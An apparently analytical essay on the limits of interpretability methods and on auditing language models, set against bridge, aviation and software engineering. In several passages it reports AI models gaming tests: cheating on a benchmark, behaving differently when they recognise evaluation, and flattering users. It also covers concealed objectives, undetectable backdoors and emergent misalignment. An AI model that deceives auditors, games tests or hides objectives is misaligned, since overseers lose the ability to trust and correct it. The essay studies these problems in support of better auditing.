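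A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations using a few features at a time from a long list. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. However, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features for any model, and researchers have found features that look meaningful even in models with random weights.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains how activation patching tests part of a model. Researchers run the model on a normal text and on an altered one that lacks the relevant information. They copy the part's activations from the altered run into the normal one to test whether they are necessary for the answer, and in the other direction to test whether they are enough to restore it.

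The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons (single activations in one type of layer) to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on this signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about any particular city, so the effect of zeroing does not show that the neurons hold facts about capitals. Patching can also understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes make up for it when researchers disable it.

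Researchers use circuit tracing to look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. One automated method removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal makes a noticeable difference. Anthropic's version first replaces parts of the model with a simpler network whose features people can label, then draws a graph of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. The graph describes this modified model, so researchers have to check it against the original.

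The test of a circuit can also be too easy. Researchers often keep all of the selected components' outgoing connections, though the circuit supposedly needs only a few. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The size of the components matters too. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task but also across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks but also vary from one example to the next.

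### Causal abstraction on a small network

Causal abstraction is a stricter test. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a group of the network's activations. The researcher then changes the variables and their matching activations in corresponding ways and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses causal abstraction as a common language for patching, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and several other methods.

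Here is a simplified version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Psychologists show a child or a chimpanzee two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Work out P, whether the first pair matches.
2. Work out Q, whether the second pair matches.
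3. Answer "yes" if P and Q agree.

Now take a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

and answers "yes" when y is 0. If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. So the researcher matches P to h₁ and h₂ together, and Q to h₃ and h₄. To test P, the researcher copies h₁ and h₂ from one run into another:

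| Run | First pair | Second pair | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Second | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| First, with h₁ and h₂ from the second | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The same change to the algorithm sets P to "no match". Q is already "no match", so the algorithm also outputs "yes". If the algorithm's output matches the network's for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

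This is close to Ashby's homomorphism, the simplified machine that an observer gets by merging states. The researcher has merged two states of h₁ and h₂, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into the single state "no match", which is safe because the next step treats them alike. Causal abstraction also requires the simplified machine to give the right answer when someone overrides part of the real one. Suppose an engineer adds a fifth number, h₅, that also records whether the first pair matches but doesn't feed into anything. On every ordinary run, h₅ and Q together predict the answer perfectly. But overriding h₅ doesn't change the answer, which shows that the network doesn't use it. In Ashby's terms, the overrides are extra inputs to the box.

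Real networks are rarely organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the same task in which researchers could find no separate groups of neurons for P and Q. They found the algorithm only when they measured combinations of neurons' activations, which amounts to rotating the axes. This requires searching for the right combinations, and a search with enough freedom can appear to find an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

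### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to count the possible explanations. One had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways on average, or 45,543 ways across all the circuits. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for activations that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

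The same neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. It is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.75.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had only one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A language model performs far more tasks than any of these toy networks, so the results may exaggerate the problem.

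Many of these explanations also conflict less than one might expect from the numbers. The weights describe the network completely, and nobody disputes them. An AND gate and an OR gate are both simplifications of the same three-level neuron, each made by merging a different pair of its levels. But the two gates imply different results if someone sets the neuron to 0.6, so an auditor can't treat them as interchangeable.

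Different circuits in a language model can also perform the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. It reports two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. With all other connections switched off, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. The paper also reports a circuit of only three connections and, for each of the three, good alternative circuits that leave it out.

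Chen and colleagues believe that such circuits coexist when the model runs normally. They may be right, but GPT-2 has about 32,500 of these connections, and choosing which ones to keep is a bit like training. A program that makes those choices may assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model doesn't.

Yavuz's second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the rest of the model running. The company Goodfire had reported that one model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when researchers remove a group of 18 neurons. To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets. He replaced the activations of each subset with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest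 subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

Across all questions and models, replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

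However, different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models that were copying sequences of tokens. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but each circuit's connections also worked on the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by the circuits gave at least 99% of their performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models that did use two different rules, and could distinguish the rules with their tests. At least some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from the search method, which has to choose between connections that have similar effects.

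That is reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model copies text, but less so for a developer who wants to delete a dangerous ability, because removing one circuit may leave another that can do the same thing.

### Mappings that fit anything

The number of explanations also depends on how freely researchers may match an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this matching is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that each layer can be set to produce any given output. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

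The mapping can act, roughly, as an enormous lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would output, and supplies activations that produce that output. John Searle had earlier raised a similar problem in philosophy, suggesting that, under some description of its molecules, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They took language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task with the names, and trained a flexible mapping between the models and a simple algorithm for the task. The interventions gave the answer the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. The mapping had learned the task, and the model did little more than store the input.

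The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which combine activations by weighted sums. In the same experiments, the fit of linear mappings followed the model's progress in training much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues could give no principled reason to prefer them, and some networks appear to store information in ways a linear mapping would miss.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can mislead too. Suppose a number g inside a model is −3 if a sentence is about a man and 3 if it is about a woman. Another number, n, controls the verb, giving "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. n is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman" because both are singular, and g has no effect on the verb.

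A researcher now measures the sum g + n and the difference g − n. For the man, the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For the woman, the sum is 2. The researcher copies the woman's sum into the man's sentence and leaves the difference unchanged. The only numbers with a sum of 2 and a difference of −2 are g = 0 and n = 2, so the model now writes "are". The researcher's choice of measurement made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

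The researchers found a mapping like this in a real language model. A second case is more worrying because the explanation was plausible. Other researchers had suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers might keep track of whether to carry a one. The researchers could often switch the carry off using a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, which would change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two directions the mapping used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently hardly needed them, although other components may have compensated.

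In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the feature was genuine, and the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb. So a researcher can detect some false explanations by checking whether the direction that separates the inputs aligns with the one that controls the output, and whether the model's behavior depends on them. A successful intervention alone isn't enough to show that an explanation is correct.

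### Ways to choose between explanations

Testing explanations on new inputs rules out many bad ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on some names, and it failed on others. Geiger and colleagues also think prediction and generalisation are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

An explanation that succeeds on new inputs can still be wrong. Yavuz's 12 neurons had much the same effect on capital questions that he hadn't used to select them, although they apparently held no facts about capitals. Swapping activations between questions was a better test, because it should have changed the answer if the neurons held facts but not if they supplied a constant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating such rival explanations explicitly and comparing the results with those from a network with random weights. Auditors could easily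 adopt the random-weights comparison, since it needs only another copy of the network and the same analysis.

An auditor may also not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. People can use either to build a bridge. Similarly, an auditor might accept 50 different circuits as explanations of how a model recognises a request for weapons advice, if they all imply that the model will refuse.

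I think this is the best reply for many audits, but it depends on the explanations agreeing about the cases that matter.

Monitoring requires only one reliable warning sign, even if the full mechanism is unknown. Claim B, that a model has no hidden objective, is much harder to verify, because two explanations can give the same predictions for every input an auditor has tried but different predictions for a situation that has never come up. An auditor can set activations by hand to imitate such a situation, but only if they know which ones to set.

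### From full understanding to useful signals

Circuit tracing still leaves most behaviour unexplained. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on complete explanations. Its leader, Neel Nanda, described the new approach in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems relevant to safety and judges its methods by measurable results on current models. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering (adding a fixed pattern to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. Seth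 and Sankarapu link the wider change of direction to findings that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks.

This approach avoids much of the uniqueness problem, since a researcher can measure whether steering works without knowing the mechanism. But researchers who take it may stop looking for the mechanism too early. A reader commenting on the team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them.

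Anthropic remains more ambitious. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the long-term aim to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The company's tools have since detected some concealment that didn't appear in models' written reasoning, but an auditor using them without the training data missed a planted objective in most attempts.

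### Showing that something is absent

Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but can't easily prove that a model contains no circuits for deception, which he considers extremely hard. He asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, summed up the most ambitious vision of interpretability as "probably dead".

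Nanda doesn't conclude that auditors should stop looking inside models. No other method is highly reliable against very capable systems either, and internal evidence is valuable if it catches failures that behavioural tests miss. This is a good argument for using both internal evidence and behavioural tests, but it doesn't prove claim B.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some learning algorithms and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a fault that no practical test will detect, even with full access to the weights.

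That result concerns a saboteur who builds a model to defeat inspection. It rules out a method that detects every possible planted fault, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable ones. Such training could still produce faults that are very hard to find, and only experiments on trained models can show how often it does. An auditor who suspects sabotage needs evidence about who controlled the training as well as access to the finished weights.

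## How language models differ from bridges, aircraft and ordinary software

Ashby counted even a bicycle as a black box, because nobody sees the forces between its atoms. People still ride bicycles down steep hills without worrying about this, so why not trust a language model too? Two other passages in Ashby's book suggest an answer, although neither is about trust.

### What the nature of girders permits

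In S.6/14, Ashby points out that no engineer could design a bridge atom by atom. Engineers treat whole girders as units instead, and this works because "the nature of girders permits this simplification". A one-tonne steel girder contains about 10²⁸ atoms, but an engineer can predict how far it will sag from four numbers:

δ = FL³ / (48EI)

Here δ is the sag at the middle of a girder that rests on supports at both ends. F is a weight hanging from the middle, L is the girder's length, E is the stiffness of steel, and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Doubling the weight doubles the sag, until the steel starts to bend permanently. People had to find out that girders behave this simply, and other things might not.

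In the other passage, S.6/18, Ashby writes that an observer can predict the behaviour of several Black Boxes joined in a known pattern after fully studying each one, which means learning how it responds to anything the others might do to it. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but they form a solid when they mix. This would surprise someone who knew only that they were gases, but it could be predicted from complete knowledge of how their molecules respond to one another.

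A cyclist can trust a bicycle without knowing what its atoms are doing, because its tubes and chain behave simply and connect in known ways. The fact that a bicycle has unseen parts is no reason to trust a different black box.

### A bridge that left out a variable

Engineers can also choose the wrong simplification. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its main span was 2,800 feet long and only about 39 feet wide, and the girders that stiffened the deck were 8 feet deep. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* quotes the 1941 report of a federal panel of three engineers, which found that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces". The designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for how a moving deck and the air around it affect each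 other.

A simplified equation shows what they missed:

Jθ″ + (c − kU)θ′ + sθ = 0

Here θ is the angle of the deck's twist, θ′ is the speed of twisting, and θ″ is the rate at which that speed changes. J measures how hard it is to set the deck turning, s is the deck's stiffness, and c is the friction that damps the motion. U is the wind speed, and k depends on the deck's shape. In a light wind, c − kU is positive and any twisting dies away. Once U is greater than c/k, the wind adds more energy than friction removes, so each twist is larger than the last. A static calculation treats the deck as motionless, so θ′ is zero and the term that makes the twisting grow, (c − kU)θ′, disappears.

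This is roughly what engineers call torsional flutter, which the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives as the main explanation for the collapse. In Ashby's terms, the designers had merged states they needed to distinguish. An observer who records only the deck's angle can't tell a level deck at rest from one passing through level during a violent twist.

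The deck had moved up and down in the wind during construction and afterward, and wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. But by the 1930s, according to WSDOT, leading designers blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

The replacement bridge has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway that let the wind through. Drivers can use it even though experts still disagree about some details of the collapse. In 1941 the federal panel thought that engineers already knew enough to build safe suspension bridges, and that more research would mainly make them cheaper. A safety margin can therefore make up for missing knowledge, as long as engineers know which properties need one. Bridges built with US federal money must now go through wind-tunnel tests, which check for the effect that the old calculations left out.

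### Failure rates that nobody can test

Aircraft engineers have a problem much like the language-model auditor's. Regulators want each potentially catastrophic failure of an airliner to happen less than once in 10⁹ hours of flight. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of this number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If none of 100 possible catastrophic failures should happen in that time, each must have a rate of about 1 in 10⁹ hours or less.

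But 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years, and the 3/n rule would require a single test aircraft to fly three times that long without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies of a system on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

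Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, added other kinds of evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice. Even combined, these often fell short of what was needed by several orders of magnitude. Some readers took the paper to set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

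They also say that cheap computing lets engineers simulate a huge number of tests, so engineers now have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether it marks the results correctly. This applies even more to language models. With 10,000 copies of a model working on ten-second tasks, a developer could run a billion tests in about 12 days. It would be harder to find a billion realistic tasks and mark the answers.

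### What aviation relies on

Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Part of the official explanation is DO-178B, a set of guidelines with 66 objectives for the most critical software, such as being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. As Rushby points out, this is puzzling because the objectives concern whether the software is correct, whereas the target is a failure rate.

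One solution is to treat careful development as evidence that the software has no faults. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of surviving another n. But if the engineers are already 95% confident that it has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the same record supports confidence in about 10n more hours without a failure. An aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year would then need only 10,000 hours of testing. Its first year in service would help to justify the second, though the earliest passengers would take a somewhat greater risk than later ones.

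A lot depends on that prior confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger who doesn't know which group a new type belongs to faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the safety analysis is wrong. A figure like 10⁻⁹ is therefore a poor guide to the real risk unless people also know how often such analyses are wrong.

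The sociologist John Downer thinks the calculations matter much less than they appear to. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he attributes aviation's success mainly to manufacturers changing their designs very slowly, accumulating enormous experience of flying them, and learning from every accident. They adopted electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airliners have rounded windows because Comet airliners broke up in the early 1950s, after pressure tests had failed to reveal how stress built up at the corners of their windows.

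Concorde was a radically new design. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, so Downer considers it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But one crash is very little evidence, and its true crash rate could plausibly have been anything from 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. The wider argument is still convincing without Concorde, because 10⁹ hours of experience can support a claim that no feasible test programme could.

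Aviation's methods can still fail when software meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus overran a runway in Warsaw after its software, as specified, delayed some of the braking until it detected that the plane had landed.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, but it included MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and Boeing withheld this from the regulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

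WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that both Boeing and the regulator had concluded that the aircraft complied with the rules. Boeing employees did some of the checking on the regulator's behalf. In 2011, Rushby mentioned the argument that such insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers can. But the congressional committee found several cases in which these employees had failed to report possible safety problems. The same could happen if AI companies did most of their own auditing.

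### Conditions for trusting what nobody fully understands

Bridges and aircraft suggest eight conditions that help people trust things without complete knowledge:

| Condition | Example from a bridge | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts have specifications | Each girder has a stated strength | Only for the basic arithmetic |
| The couplings are known | Drawings show every joint | Only for the basic arithmetic |
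| Small changes have small effects | 1% more weight gives 1% more sag | Not reliably |
| There are safety margins | Girders are stronger than they need to be | Open |
| The range of use is bounded | A sign gives the weight limit | For some products |
| Similar items have a failure history | Engineers have studied earlier collapses | Partly |
| Testing doesn't change behaviour | Steel can't recognise an inspector | No, for many recent models |
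| The item stays the same after approval | Rust is slow, and inspectors look for it | If the developer freezes it |

People don't insist on all eight conditions. They accepted aspirin before they knew how it worked because it had a long record of use, and a language model that fails one condition might likewise make up for it by doing well on others.

### Parts, couplings and small changes

At the level of arithmetic, a language model meets Ashby's condition for coupled parts better than any bridge does, because the weights and the program specify every operation and connection. But in general, engineers can predict the output from them only by running the model. An engineer would be in a similar position if they knew everything about a girder's atoms but had no formula for its sag.

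Auditors of language models have no equivalent of the girder, a larger part with a short and reliable description. Interpretability researchers have proposed candidates, but two of GPT-2's attention heads that supposedly did the same job differed greatly in how well they withstood small disturbances. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a proposed standard for American aircraft software that would require engineers to show that any part not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. This rule would cover nearly all of a language model, because training sets the weights without deriving any of them from a requirement.

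Larger parts of a language model can also be connected in surprising ways, whereas a bridge engineer doesn't expect changing the handrail to weaken the towers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were then misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans.

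Small changes in the input can also matter. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift a Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to punctuation, but adding one line about a benchmark still sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating.

Testing a language model shows less about nearby cases than testing a girder does. If a girder safely carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will carry 15. An auditor who sees a model answer two similar questions safely has some reason to expect a safe answer to a third, but no formula guarantees it.

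### Margins and the range of use

Suppose a girder's steel starts to bend permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals, and the engineer allows no more than 150 in normal use. The load could then be two thirds higher than planned before the girder was damaged. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model, or what it would mean for a model to be 1.7 times as honest as it needs to be.

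Auditors could measure how many hours experts need to break a model's safeguards. This number is useful, but it could drop to minutes if somebody published a working method, whereas steel doesn't get weaker when people learn how to break it. The closest thing to a safety margin today may be the gap between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause a catastrophe. METR relied mainly on limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but this gap shrinks as models improve. Developers can more easily build margins around the model, for instance by giving it fewer permissions than its job could justify.

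Restricting what a model is used for also helps. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise its notes can say what normal inputs look like and what counts as a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose chatbot. Bridges have unexpected users too, such as drivers of overweight lorries, but these drivers don't try thousands of variations to find one that makes the bridge collapse, as someone attacking a chatbot can.

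### Track records, tests and updates

Language models accumulate use much faster than aircraft. A service with 10 million conversations a day reaches a billion in 100 days. If its developer could notice every serious failure and found none, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 3 in a billion conversations for that model and that mix of users. But developers can miss failures for months, as Anthropic did with its January incident.

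Experience with language models also goes out of date quickly. Airliner manufacturers keep their designs stable partly so that old lessons still apply. A new language model may share its basic architecture with the last one, but it has different weights and new abilities, and often a different training method. In this respect a new frontier model is more like Concorde than like the next version of a familiar airliner. The records of earlier models are good evidence about common faults, such as invented citations, but weak evidence about what the new model would do with an ability that none of them had.

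Evaluation awareness breaks another condition, though language models aren't the first products to behave differently in tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on real journeys. Volkswagen's engineers installed the software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. If an auditor doesn't account for whether the model classifies its situation as a test, the results can look fine, much as they could at Tacoma if nobody accounted for the speed of the deck's twist.

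The last condition is largely up to the developer. A model's weights don't wear out, so a company could keep one version available for years, but often it doesn't. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. The company's routine tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A hospital could avoid this kind of surprise by insisting on a frozen version, but it would then miss any improvements.

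### Where a model is easier to study

Language models are in some ways easier to test than physical structures. Copies of a model are identical, so an auditor can experiment on one and apply the results to the others without damaging them, whereas girders vary, so breaking one gives only an estimate of the next one's strength. Models also don't wear out. As Butler and Finelli say of software in general, any faults are there from the beginning, so an auditor doesn't have to work out whether a failure comes from bad design or age.

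The record of a language model's failure can also be complete. A developer that has saved a failed conversation can replay it from just before the failure as often as it likes. After the Comet crashes, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put a whole aircraft in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin burst. Aircraft engineers took decades to learn from accidents, whereas a developer might learn as much about one particular fault in an afternoon.

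However, copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so asking one to check another gives much less protection than an independent check would. If each of two independent engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Aviation relies heavily on this kind of multiplication. It doesn't work for two copies of the same model. Using a different model helps, but nobody can assume that its mistakes will be independent. Butler and Finelli found that assumption hard to justify even for programs written by separate teams.

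### Software that has outgrown its makers

A defender of language models can accept all these differences from bridges and compare the models to ordinary software instead. Banks and hospitals depend on the Linux kernel, which runs most web servers and Android phones, even though nobody understands all of it in detail. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish, and programmers would have rewritten much of it by then.

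Ordinary software also fails some of these conditions. Changing one character can make a working program crash. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of software dependability*, suspected that people would never engineer software in the sense in which they engineer an aero-engine.

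This is a good reply to anyone who thinks trust requires complete understanding. But programmers can usually understand the part of a large program that concerns them. They can find the code that calculates interest, read what it is supposed to do, test it alone and replace it. They can also keep the most critical code small and separate from the rest, which is how researchers were able to verify the seL4 kernel. Nobody can yet isolate the part of a language model that gives medical advice and check only that part.

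People also tolerate a lot of failure in ordinary software because they can usually recover from it. A bank whose program sends a payment to the wrong account has a record of it and can often get the money back. The comparison supports using language models where people notice mistakes and can undo them, but gives much less support to relying on them where the first serious failure would be irreversible. Engineers try not to depend on 40 million lines of ordinary code there either, and put a smaller system that they can check thoroughly between the software and the danger.
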